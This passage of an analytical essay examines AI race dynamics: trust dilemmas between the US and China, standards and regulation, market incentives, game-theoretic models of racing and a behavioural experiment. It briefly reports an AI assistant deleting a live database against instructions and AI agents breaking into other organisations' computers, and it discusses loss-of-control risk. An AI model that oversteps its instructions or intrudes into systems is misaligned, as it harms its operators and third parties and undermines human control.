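The usual objection is that China will race whatever the United States does, so American restraint would leave most of the danger in place and give China the lead as well. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that no government can be certain its rival will race, and that a country which holds back makes its rival less likely to do so. They don't say what a country should do if it is certain.

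Much depends on what each country wants. In a prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back. In a trust dilemma, each prefers to hold back as long as the other does, and races only out of fear that the other will. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence presents a trust dilemma. Both papers illustrate the choice with made-up scores, in which higher is better for the country concerned:

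| What happens | Katzke and Futerman | Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries hold back | 10 | 3 |
| The country races and its rival holds back | 2 | 3 |
| Both countries race | 1 | 1 |
| The country holds back and its rival races | 0 | 0 |

Under Katzke and Futerman's scores, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. Inspections could then be far from perfect and still give it enough confidence to hold back. But if the score for both countries holding back were 3 instead of 10, the chance would have to be better than even.

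Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's scores give less support for restraint. If its rival holds back, a country scores 3 whether or not it races, but if its rival races, it does better by racing too. Any doubt that the rival will hold back therefore favours racing. Their case for restraint depends on the claim that one country's choice influences the other's, and on agreements or threats that would change the scores.

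Agreements need ways to verify that each side is keeping its word. Katzke and Futerman expect general arms control for AI to fail, because inspectors could hardly tell military uses from civilian ones and would learn secrets while trying. They are more hopeful about a ban on superintelligence, since satellites can see huge data centres and whistleblowers can report what happens inside. They admit that verifying a ban would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or use fewer chips. It would also be harder if companies reached superintelligence by improving products already used across the economy, because inspectors would have to tell a forbidden project from the next version of a chatbot.

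Enforcement is another problem. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that there are few concrete proposals strong enough to stop a major power. One idea is for countries to deter each other by threatening to sabotage any project that gets too far ahead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might gain some time, but if data centres became too secure to hack, countries could only threaten missile strikes. A 2026 Irish Times column, *Why the world must agree to regulate AI*, supports a pact between the United States and China but predicts that the attempt to regulate AI will fail.

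### Who gains from caution

When the leading company asks everyone to slow down, its rivals may suspect that it wants to keep its lead. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times made this accusation in *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), six days after Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. In the article, the analyst Zhang Xiaorong called the proposal an attempt to turn "short-term tech leads into lasting institutional barriers". Another analyst said that newcomers would struggle to pay for the additional testing and auditing that large companies can afford. The newspaper added that Amodei's essay appeared the day after news of Anthropic's plan to raise $100 billion on the stock market, and that the company was still buying computing power on a vast scale.

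In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) makes a similar complaint from the United States. He believes Amodei is sincere but says that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, and that the company would revise any that hindered it. He also doubts that evaluators working inside AI companies would stay independent. If they earned far less than the staff around them, they would soon apply for jobs there, and if the company's backers paid them well, they would have a reason to please the company. He says supervisors inside banks are effective because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines.

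A selfish motive doesn't make a claim false. If AI is as dangerous as Amodei says, slowing down is a good idea even if it makes Anthropic richer. Global Times has interests of its own, since the Chinese state owns it and Amodei wants to keep advanced chips from Chinese companies.

Self-interest explains some of the proposals better than others. Export controls and measures against distillation hold back Chinese rivals and burden Anthropic little. A compulsory wait before using a new model to build the next one would slow Anthropic too, so it is harder to attribute to self-interest. Karpf's point about evaluators concerns whether the measure would work, whatever the motive behind it, and a law could address that problem. Amodei wants the government to require testing and auditing, though Karpf objects that Anthropic has already adopted these practices.

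Even a mistaken suspicion can hinder a joint slowdown, which needs the agreement of the countries and companies that are behind. Amodei asks China to accept limits on the pace of AI while arguing that the American lead should be as large as possible. When asked about Amodei's views in September, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that fear-mongering and confrontation would only hamper the global governance of AI.

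## The case for leading in reliability and standards instead of capability

Some people want their country to lead in AI but think governments are trying to lead in the wrong thing. They believe mature engineering and common rules make a technology safe, and that a country or firm should aim to lead in those.

Arbel and Tokson propose that the United States government weigh the costs and benefits of regulating AI, as it does with medicines, cars and toxic chemicals. They would still protect the country's lead in capability, mainly through investment in chip design, chip-making machines, data centres and power generation. But they don't think the lead is valuable enough to override everything else. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) calls the opposite view the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that removing safety oversight will bring security through dominance in AI.

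In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied how engineers in aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries define reliability. They concluded that reliability is separate from capability, since even a system with modest capabilities can be very dependable at the jobs it was designed for.

Reliability mainly prevents accidents. It does less to prevent misuse, because a system that follows every instruction correctly will also follow a criminal's. It reduces the risk of losing control of an agent if the agent reliably stays within its permissions, but may increase that risk if the agent reliably completes its task by any available means.

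### Spreading AI through the economy

A government that puts reliability first may fear that a rival with more capable models will become more powerful. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding gives a reason to doubt this in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He studies general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which nearly every part of the economy can use. He explains in *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding*, published by China Leadership Monitor, that a technology has a significant effect only when it spreads to the people who could use it.

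*Tomorrow's Electricity* (Wellisz, 2024) summarises Ding's book, which argues that the adoption of technology across many industries drives long-run growth and decides which countries become great powers. An older theory holds instead that countries rise by dominating a few leading industries. Ding bases his argument on statistical analysis and the history of Britain, the United States, Germany and Japan. In Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?* (2025), he applied it to the rivalry between the United States and China.

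Ding's theory is about national power, but it also matters for safety. If adoption over many years matters most, a country loses little by releasing a model three months later, so it has less reason to skip tests. It also has a reason to make AI dependable, because hospitals and factories are unlikely to rely on systems they don't trust.

The theory is less reassuring about uses of AI that don't need to spread through the economy. A single intelligence agency with a model like Mythos Preview could break into a rival's power grid even if no factory in its own country used AI. A short lead could also matter a great deal in a fast takeoff. And a government that cares only about adoption might push unreliable systems into hospitals to raise the adoption rate, which would expose more people to their failures.

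### What buyers reward

Companies have a commercial reason to make AI reliable if customers will pay for reliability, and customers say they care about it. According to Rabanser and colleagues, Anthropic asked more than 80,000 people about AI, and the concern they mentioned most often was unreliability, including false answers and the work of checking them. Fortune (2026) discussed a survey in which business users compared AI to a capable intern who needs supervision. They would tolerate almost no errors in finance, legal work or compliance, and they wanted to see a product work on their own messy data before committing to it.

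The market-research firm NewtonX asked 240 executives to rank eight reasons for choosing a generative AI tool. Ford reports in *NewtonX research finds reliability is the determining factor when buying AI* that 52.1% put reliability first, compared with 39.2% for functionality and 23.8% for price. Ford also wonders whether familiar brands influenced these judgements. An executive who assumes that a famous company's model must be reliable is choosing it for the company's fame.

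These surveys record what buyers say, which may differ from what they pay for. Buyers also have trouble comparing products. In a survey reported by the trade publication CFOtech, 36% of respondents said independent validation builds trust, and a commentator complained of "unsubstantiated and incomparable claims" from sellers.

Some buyers rely on developers' documents in place of independent tests. VentureBeat advises companies to look at system cards, in which developers describe a model's tests and risks. It suggests that a 153-page card is more useful to purchasing departments than a 60-page one. A longer card may disclose more, but its length doesn't show that the model is safer. If independent laboratories ran the same tests on every model, buyers could compare the results directly.

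### Rules that bind every developer

A shared rule can prevent a race to the bottom. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, point out that when all companies cut safety, they end up in much the same order as before but with riskier products. If a rule made them all test their models properly, none would lose its place, and all the products would be safer.

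When companies compete by cutting prices or safety, they end up worse off than if they had all held back. Customers still benefit from lower prices, but cutting safety can harm the public as well.

*Standards for AI Governance* (Cihon, 2019) distinguishes standards that companies follow willingly from standards that need enforcement. A phone maker wants its phones to connect with other companies' phones, so it has reason to follow a common technical standard. A factory saves money by ignoring a pollution standard, because the pollution harms other people. Many AI safety standards need enforcement for the same reason.

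Standards bodies such as ISO can't force anyone to comply, but governments and large customers can. The US Department of Defense, for example, can name a standard when it asks for bids, write it into the contract and use it to check the supplier's work. Multinational companies can make similar demands of their suppliers. Companies that follow a standard may also pay less for insurance and be better protected in lawsuits. World Trade Organization rules require member countries to base their product regulations on suitable international standards where these exist, although countries have successfully resolved few disputes under them.

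A company that has to follow a costly rule at home may want foreign competitors to follow it too. After the United States restricted chemicals that damage the ozone layer, DuPont lobbied for a worldwide ban so that its rivals would face the same limits. Cihon expects that strict AI rules in one large market could spread this way. He also warns that countries may attract AI companies with weak rules. Governments have rarely competed like this in other industries because laws and investments change slowly, but he thinks the stakes in AI could make such competition more likely.

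### Learning from other developers' failures

Rabanser and colleagues describe how an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to. A detailed incident report would let other companies test their own assistants for the same fault.

A company has little reason to report its AI failures voluntarily, because doing so damages its reputation and helps competitors, who may keep quiet about their own. Requiring every company to report removes much of this disadvantage. Shared definitions also help, because engineers can't combine reports if one company counts a deleted file as an incident and another counts only lawsuits.

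AI companies can't safely share everything, since a full account of an advanced system might help thieves or encourage rivals to go faster. Cihon therefore favours partial openness. A company can publicly commit to a standard, so others learn something about its practices but not how it builds its models. In its summary of his report, the Future of Humanity Institute adds that standards can help developers share information about threats and how to reduce them without encouraging a race.

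Agreement on how to measure a danger can also lead to agreement on limiting it. Cihon cites the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which provided the framework for the Montreal Protocol, a treaty adopted and enforced worldwide. The United States and China have agreed to exchange methods for testing models, and could conceivably follow a similar path.

### Why buyers don't pay to prevent disasters

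A bank notices if its AI system gets one invoice in fifty wrong, and it can switch to a better product within weeks. But the bank can't tell whether the same system has a tiny chance of causing a catastrophe.

Askell and colleagues explain that a market produces safe goods only when companies know how dangerous their products are, customers know it too, and companies lose sales or face lawsuits or fines for the harm they cause. AI may not meet any of these conditions. Customers can't inspect a complex model themselves, and even its developers may not understand why it behaves as it does. Much of the harm could also fall on people who never bought the product, as when a car with faulty brakes hits a pedestrian.

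Suppose an AI product has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that would cost outsiders $1 trillion. The expected harm is $100 million a year, so it would be worth spending up to that amount to remove the danger. But a company worth $50 billion can't lose more than its own value, so its expected loss is only $5 million a year. If it cared only about profit, it would spend no more than that on prevention.

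Customers wouldn't make up the difference, because they would bear little of the harm. They also couldn't learn about the danger from the product's record. After ten years there would be a 99.9% chance that nothing had gone wrong, so the record would probably look just as good as that of a product a hundred times safer.

Aviation regulators face the same difficulty. The US Federal Aviation Administration aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, according to Rabanser and colleagues. A single aircraft would have to fly nonstop for about 114,000 years to log a billion hours, so no airline could check the figure from its own experience.

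An AI agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% could still get a high average score. Rabanser and colleagues therefore leave safety out of their overall reliability score and treat any decline in safety as a separate warning. A company that used only the overall score to sell its product could improve the product's everyday performance while the risk of disaster grew.

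Askell and colleagues reply that safety doesn't have to depend on buyers alone. They point out that drug companies also gain by reaching the market early but don't all cut safety. They think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, legal liability and industry rules have made unsafe products costly for the companies that sell them. They also note that people who work at AI companies care about more than profit, so an analysis based only on commercial incentives describes a worst case.

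This is a good reply, but it makes the argument depend on the law. Pressure from buyers may be enough to make an AI system handle invoices correctly, but preventing rare disasters requires someone with the power to demand tests before release, because a lawsuit afterwards can't recover more than the company has.

### Whether standards can keep up

Experts from many countries and companies need time to agree on a standard, and AI developers may replace the model under discussion before the experts finish. Cihon answers that standards bodies can reach consensus without unanimity, and that small changes to a draft can often settle a dispute. ISO and IEEE, an engineers' association, also have regular procedures for updating their standards.

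A standard lasts longer if it covers a company's processes instead of the details of its product. A rule that developers must test each model for dangerous abilities before release can stay in force as models change. But somebody still has to update the tests and decide what counts as passing, which is the difficult part for frontier models. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) notes that people who call for frontier safety standards often don't make clear what kind they need.

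Standards are harder to apply to research than to products. Cihon found no precedent for standards that govern fundamental research, and he thought companies were unlikely to adopt safety standards for it without a concerted effort. Customers can ask for a certificate for a finished product, but they rarely see the experiments behind it. The trade rules that help spread product standards also don't apply to research. This gap is serious if a company could lose control of a model before selling anything.

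Askell and colleagues think that if one company suddenly leaped years ahead, customers and courts would react too late, so oversight in advance would matter more. Developing frontier models more slowly would give standards bodies more time to provide that oversight. Arbel and Tokson include slower development among the policies that people overlook when they talk about AI as a race.

### Rules that suit the companies that write them

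A leading company may support a standard because it already complies. Compliance can also be expensive for newcomers. Cihon reports that certification for ISO 14001, an environmental management standard, can cost more than $100,000 per facility.

Governments also have an interest in international standards. If a country's national standard becomes the international one, its companies will already have products that comply, and they may own patents that everyone else must pay to use. Cihon cites one estimate that the American company Qualcomm held about 15% of the patents for 5G mobile networks and Chinese companies held about 10%.

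Countries that stay out of standard-setting may suffer for it. Cihon contrasts the American machine-tool industry, which didn't try to influence global standards and declined steeply, with the German and Italian industries, which did and remained strong. The comparison doesn't show how much of the decline was due to standards, but it helps explain why governments want to take part in setting them.

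Standards bodies offer some protection against capture, since they generally require participants to support proposals with technical arguments. Cihon admits that this doesn't remove politics, because the same technical reasoning can support several versions of a standard, each benefiting different parties. A company can also promote a good rule out of self-interest. DuPont wanted to burden its competitors, but the ban it lobbied for still protected the ozone layer.

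Trying to lead in standards can therefore make it harder to agree on common ones. Brookings (2024) found that the United States, China and the European Union all consider standards critical to their AI strategies, and warned that government involvement can undermine the research-driven process that makes standards useful. If each government promotes rules that favour its own companies, the result may be several incompatible sets of rules. A developer could then still gain by taking less care where the rules are weakest.

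## Does a larger lead make the leader more careful? Models and an experiment

People who want a lead expect the leader to take more care because it has time to spare. Whether care is in the leader's interest depends on how its followers would respond. Researchers study such questions with game theory. They specify what each developer wants and can do, then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer would gain by changing only its own. With such a model, they can see which assumptions make a lead good for safety and which make it useless or harmful, but they can't predict what a particular company will do.

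### How a lead buys safety in the simplest model

Most later work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI system. Each team has a capability c, which measures how good it is at building AI, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. Precautions therefore make a team's AI safer but slow the team down.

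How much a team will risk depends on how much it minds losing. Armstrong and colleagues give a team's own success a value of 1 and a disaster a value of 0. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities, and the leader's capability exceeds the next team's by Δ. The leader's safety level follows in four steps:

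1. If the leader's safety level is s, the follower can overtake only by choosing a level below s − Δ. Its AI would then work with a probability just under s − Δ, and that is also the value it expects from overtaking.
2. If the follower stays behind, the leader's AI works with probability s. The follower values that success at 1 − e, so it expects s(1 − e).
3. The follower therefore stays behind as long as s − Δ is no greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.
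4. The leader has no reason to be less safe than this, because it would win anyway. If it were safer, the follower would overtake. It therefore chooses s = Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ/e is more than 1.

As a single formula, s = min(1, Δ/e), which is the result Armstrong and colleagues give.

A lead of 0.2 is a fifth of what a team could gain by dropping every precaution. With enmity at 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. If enmity rises to 1 and the lead stays the same, the safety level falls to 0.2 ÷ 1 = 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. The follower now thinks a victory for the leader is as bad as a disaster, so it has nothing to lose by risking one. If the leader then raised its safety level to 0.3, the follower would accept a 90% chance of disaster to overtake it.

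In this model a larger lead never makes the leader less careful, and a lead as large as the enmity makes the leader completely safe. Halving the enmity improves safety as much as doubling the lead. But trying to widen a lead may make a rival more hostile, as in the security dilemma, and greater enmity can outweigh the larger lead. If the lead grew from 0.2 to 0.3 while enmity doubled from 0.5 to 1, the leader's safety level would fall from 0.4 to 0.3.

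Armstrong and colleagues assume the same enmity between all teams. If enmity varied, the rival with the smallest ratio of lead (Δ) to enmity (e) would limit the leader's safety. Suppose an American company is 0.05 ahead of a domestic competitor, with an enmity of 0.1, and 0.2 ahead of a Chinese company, with an enmity of 1. The ratios are 0.5 and 0.2, so the Chinese company sets the limit although it is four times as far behind. If the enmity between the two American companies were 0.5, their ratio would be 0.1 and the domestic competitor would set the limit instead, so a national lead helps only if competition at home is fairly friendly.

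### More teams and more information

To study other conditions, Armstrong and colleagues assigned each team's capability at random, with every value from zero to some maximum equally likely. When the maximum is high, skill matters more than cutting corners. The table gives the chance of disaster, calculated from their formulas, when enmity is 1 and the maximum capability is 2.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
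|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams make the race more dangerous here, mainly because the top teams are closer together. The average gap between the best team and the next is 0.67 with two teams and 0.33 with five.

The risks teams take also depend on what they know about each other's capabilities and their own. Teams that know neither choose precautions suited to an average race, while teams that know both take great risks whenever the race is close. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if that capability is low. In this last case, more competitors can make the race safer if skill matters much more than cutting corners, because a weak team rarely wins against many others.

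Emery, Park and Trager (2022) point out in a draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that two of the assumptions behind these results are extreme. One is that the team with the higher score always wins, however small the difference. Luck also matters in real research, so in their model a higher score raises a team's chance of winning but doesn't guarantee it. They call a race decisive if small differences in performance greatly change that chance, and they find that more decisive races are generally more dangerous.

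Knowing each other's positions affects teams in two opposite ways. They cut corners if they learn they are close, but compete less if they learn they are far apart. As Armstrong and colleagues found, the first effect is stronger in a very decisive race, where being slightly ahead largely determines who wins. In a less decisive race, the second effect is stronger, and the race is safer if everyone knows who is ahead. Making leads public is therefore useful if the leads are large or the race is less decisive.

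The other extreme assumption is that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. Emery and colleagues let the losers' precautions matter too. In their model, the total danger grows as the losers' share of it rises. Losers tend to be weaker teams, which take fewer precautions, and each team has less reason to be careful when the result depends partly on the other teams' care. A lead may therefore make the leader safer without protecting anyone from the followers.

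### Followers who cut corners

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) conclude in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft about competition between countries, that a follower is dangerous when it is both hostile and close enough to have a chance of winning. A follower has little reason to be reckless if it thinks it can't win or hardly minds losing. In their model, each country's knowledge grows randomly over time, so the follower may catch up. In each period, a country decides whether to use a risky technology now or wait until it understands the technology better.

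If enmity is moderate or the follower is very weak, the follower waits, and the danger rises if it catches up. This supports keeping a wide lead. If enmity is high and the follower is fairly capable, it gambles on an unsafe version of the technology because it could not win otherwise. The danger then falls if the follower catches up, because it no longer needs to gamble. A leader that is moderately far ahead of a hostile and capable rival might therefore make the world safer by letting the rival catch up. The leader may also take more risks to finish before the follower tries something reckless.

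In this model, better safety methods can increase the overall danger, because countries that had been too afraid to use a dangerous technology may start using it once it becomes somewhat safer. Stafford and colleagues find that improvements reliably reduce the danger only once the technology is already fairly safe. Bitter rivals reach that point sooner than friendly ones because they were willing to use the dangerous version anyway. This complicates the advice that a leader should give away a good alignment method, since doing so helps most when the recipient would have raced regardless.

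Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when it would be in a country's own interest to stop developing superintelligence. They think governments decide between policies, so each of the two countries in their model either pauses or races. Racing carries a 15% chance of catastrophe, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers. The result depends on how far one country is ahead, how much the winner gains over the loser, how sure the countries are that anybody can build superintelligence, and how bad they think losing control would be. Four situations can arise:

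- **Both countries race.** This happens above all when they are nearly level and fear defeat more than catastrophe. Each can win by sprinting, so neither dares to stop.
- **Both would pause if they trusted each other.** This is the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe.
- **The leader pauses and the follower races.** The leader can afford the delay because it will probably win anyway. The follower sees its only chance to overtake and isn't frightened enough of catastrophe to let it pass.
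- **Both countries pause.** They fear catastrophe so much that racing isn't worthwhile, whatever the other does.

In the third situation, the lead makes the leader more careful, as Amodei hopes, but the leader's pause also gives the follower a chance to catch up. A wide gap therefore doesn't produce a joint pause unless the follower fears losing control. A pause is easier to sustain if winning brings a smaller advantage over the loser, or if neither country is sure that superintelligence is possible.

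The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which published a call to prohibit superintelligence in October 2025. The 15% is also a simplification, because the paper assumes that the risk of racing is the same for both countries, however hard they race. A desperate follower might take much larger risks than a leader that merely declined to pause.

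### When companies can watch and respond

In a model of a single contest, a developer chooses its precautions once, but real companies can slow down, watch their rivals and speed up again. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study these repeated choices in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, written after Amodei called for pacing.

In the model, two companies each choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, the highest capability that researchers and institutions can handle, rises at a constant speed g, slower than full speed. While the more advanced company is above the threshold, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A company's profits grow with its own capability, at a rate α, and shrink with its rival's, at a lower rate β. Both companies care only about profit.

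Fudenberg and Koh sum up the danger of racing in one number, the effective hazard, which is the constant rate of disaster that would reduce the value of racing as much as the real, rising risk does. Three outcomes are possible:

| Effective hazard | What the companies can sustain |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing, but no lasting restraint |
| Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α | Either racing or pacing |
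| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but not all-out racing |

The first limit is the extra profit growth each company gains if both race instead of keeping to the safety threshold. If the likelihood of disaster is below this limit, both are better off racing. The second limit is what a company gains by racing when its rival races regardless. If the likelihood of disaster is above this second limit, a company does better by slowing down for a while, even if its rival keeps racing. With g at one half, α at 2 and β at 1, the limits are 0.5 and 1.

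In the middle range, the leader's behaviour depends on what it expects the follower to do. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with a hazard of 0.9 and a leader that is exactly at the safety threshold, slightly ahead of its rival. If the leader expects the rival to catch up and then stay at the threshold too, it slows down, and both remain safe for good. If, with the same lead and hazard, it expects the rival to keep racing past the threshold, it races too, because its expected profit from racing is 0.3448, about 1.5% more than the 0.3396 from slowing down.

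When the leader does slow down, it waits for the follower to catch up, and the two then proceed together. The lead therefore starts the cooperation but does not last. In this model, using a lead for safety is much easier early than late. A leader that is already far above the threshold keeps racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would cost too much profit and leave it exposed to disaster in the meantime.

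Companies are also more likely to cooperate if safety research advances quickly, if they care more about future profits, and if racing is *more* dangerous. Greater danger has this effect only if the companies recognise it. If they underestimate it, they behave as in the first row of the table.

Hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain. Suppose two rival companies are developing AI carefully, at half of full speed, and one can keep its internal work secret for six months. If it secretly switches to full speed, it will gain a lead equal to three months of full-speed work before its rival can respond. The longer it can hide its work, the more tempting this is. Evaluators working inside the companies could shorten that time, which is an argument for Amodei's proposal even if they find no faults in the models.

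This appears to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which information makes races more dangerous. But teams in that model learn only who is ahead and can't react to each other's choices. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can see a rival speeding up and respond in time, so the rival has less to gain by trying. Publishing a ranking of AI models mostly shows who is ahead, while inspecting companies' current research can show whether one of them is speeding up.

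### The prize for getting ahead

Economists have also asked whether fewer companies would make the race safer. According to Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn found that when a fixed pool of resources is divided among more companies, the industry spends more of it on getting ahead.

Gan instead gives each company its own computing power. Three companies develop AI from the point where it can automate coding to the point where it surpasses the best human experts in every field. Each decides how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. A catastrophe would destroy the value of all three, and finishing early improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize. A company that finishes a year ahead of two tied rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with one third if all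 three finish at the same time.

In the main scenario, competing companies put half their computing power into capability research. They finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule, set to maximise the companies' total value, would make them take 69 months and reduce the chance to 6%. If the rule could delay them by no more than 12 months, the chance would still be 47%.

The companies go faster than they would under the common rule because each counts only its own third of the value that its haste puts at risk, and because each hopes to take the prize from the others. Gan calculates that under the common rule, another month of delay is justified if it reduces the danger by at least 0.25%, which is the cost of waiting for profits. A competing company would accept the delay only if it reduced the danger by at least 8.25%. The contest for the prize accounts for 7.5 percentage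 points of that.

If the prize no longer depended on speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the improvement that the common rule would bring. The contest's share depends on which cause is removed first, because the two causes reinforce each other. If companies already counted all the danger they created, ending the contest would account for only 39% of the improvement. The average of the two shares is 65%. In a second scenario, where racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, the contest's share is 69% if it is removed first, 20% if it is removed second, and 44% on average.

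In both scenarios the hope of getting ahead is a large part of the problem. Gan tests this by supposing that every company publishes its discoveries immediately, so that all of them work from the same frontier. Nobody can then get ahead, and each company's research adds to a danger it fully shares. The companies slow down to the pace of the common rule without being forced. Actual open-source releases come with a delay and leave some research private, which brings back part of the competition. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals, who could use the published discoveries, and counts only the danger of losing control, which excludes misuse by criminals.

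If only one company slowed down, the risk would fall by about a quarter as much as it would under the common rule. If one of the three slowed to the rule's pace, the others would reduce the share of computing power they spend on capability from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe would be 57%. Voluntary audits such as those in the White House Accord of September 2026 would not slow the race in this model, because they leave each company free to choose its speed.

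In the model, the chance of catastrophe rises from 53% with two companies to 81% with four, because each new competitor has a prize to lose and takes a smaller share of the danger into account. This result assumes that adding companies doesn't change the total danger at a given speed of development. If each new company brought its own danger instead, companies might race less hard as their number grew, but the total risk would still rise in the cases Gan calculated, from one company to five.

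These results favour a concentrated industry, but the models do not include the risks of concentration itself. If one company controlled frontier AI, it would have no rival to hurry it, but the industry would also be closer to the concentration of power that Katzke and Futerman warn about.

Gan took the 18 months, the 75% and the number of companies from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and assumed the 50% share of computing power, so his figures are not forecasts. He then chose the strength of the contest so that racing companies would pick exactly 50%. The model therefore estimates how strong the contest would have to be for companies to race that fast, but it can't show that real companies race because of the contest.

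The benefit of delay is also partly an assumption. Safety knowledge in the model grows every month, and half of that growth needs no computing power of its own. If researchers learned nothing during a delay, slower development would only prolong the danger, and even the common rule would not slow anyone down. Gan also notes that the companies in his model start level and can't see one another pull ahead. His results concern the harm done by seeking a lead, so we can't infer from them whether a company that already has one would be more careful.

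### An experiment with 338 people

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants play rival technology companies in a simple online game. In every round of the race, each player chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half.

The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The player ahead at the end won a prize of 100 units of the game's currency, and tied players shared it. Choosing Unsafe also paid more in each round, but these payments were at most 2.4 units, so the prize mattered far more.

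A player who won or drew could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with the fraction of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum that differed between groups. For example, in a group with a maximum of 60%, a player who chose Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of a setback.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting data, and the data supported neither. They expected people facing a maximum risk of 90% to play more safely than people facing 60%, but found no significant difference. They also expected people's general appetite for risk to predict their choices, but it did not.

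They then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people, and the clearest was imitation. In the fullest analyses, the odds of a player choosing Unsafe were roughly twice as high if the opponent had just done so (p = 0.001 or 0.002). A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.

The finding about leads is much weaker, and whether it is statistically significant depends on the method. If both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead reduced a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter (p = 0.048), after adjusting for the player's first-round choice. Without this adjustment, the effect was slightly smaller and p rose to 0.113. In a different type of analysis, p was 0.064.

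The effect of a lead also depended on the player's previous choice. Leaders who had chosen Safe in the previous round tended to play more safely as their lead grew. For leaders who had chosen Unsafe, the coefficients imply that each additional step of lead raised the odds of choosing Unsafe again by roughly a fifth. Two simpler analyses that ignored this difference also linked being ahead with slightly more unsafe play, but neither result was statistically significant at the usual threshold.

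On average, winners chose Unsafe more often than losers. This follows from the rules, which gave both players the same number of rounds and made Unsafe the only way to move faster. Whoever was ahead at any moment must have chosen Unsafe more often up to then. That makes it hard to separate the effect of being ahead from the habits of people who get ahead. It also makes the game a poor guide to leaders who are ahead because they have better chips or researchers.

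Fernández Domingos and Han conclude that fear of falling behind encourages unsafe development. The imitation result fits that explanation, although people may have copied their opponents for other reasons. The authors warn that these patterns came from exploratory analysis and do not prove cause and effect. The players risked only their own winnings, whereas an AI disaster could harm rivals and bystanders. People might take more care if others could suffer, or less if they bore only part of the loss.

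### What decides whether a lead helps

A more careful leader doesn't always make the world safer. Suppose the leader has a 20% chance of causing a disaster and the follower has an independent 10% chance, so the chance of at least one disaster is 28%. If a wider lead reduced the leader's risk to 5% but drove the follower to take a 30% risk, the total would rise to 33.5%. A model that assumes only the winner can cause a disaster leaves out this possibility. That assumption may be reasonable if the first powerful AI would prevent all others, but it is hard to defend for AI systems that several companies run at the same time.

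In these models, the follower's prospects matter as much as the size of the lead. A lead helps most if it is too wide for the follower to close by cutting corners, or if the follower wouldn't much mind losing. Against a hostile rival that still has a chance, a moderate lead could be the worst position. Nobody has measured enmity on the scale the models use, so they can't show whether the United States is in that position towards China.

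Much also depends on whether the follower would stop if the leader did, and whether each could verify that the other had stopped. Good monitoring lets a leader slow down without relying entirely on its rival's goodwill, but a leader that lacks it may keep going even if it would prefer to be careful.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the most favourable result, s = min(1, Δ/e), depends on the assumption that the leader wants a working AI and fears disaster. Such a leader uses its whole lead for safety once it is certain to win. A leader that doubted the danger, or wanted to be further ahead for its own sake, would use less. Its safety level could be anywhere below Δ/e, the most its lead would allow.

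## What the leading AI companies have done with their lead

Formal models can show when a lead would make care worthwhile, but finding out whether companies take that care requires looking at what they have done. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which make the most capable models, have published safety policies since 2023. They have copied some of each other's precautions and stopped some of their own training. They have also loosened their promises, and AI agents belonging to OpenAI and Anthropic have broken into other organisations' computers.

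### Safety policies that spread

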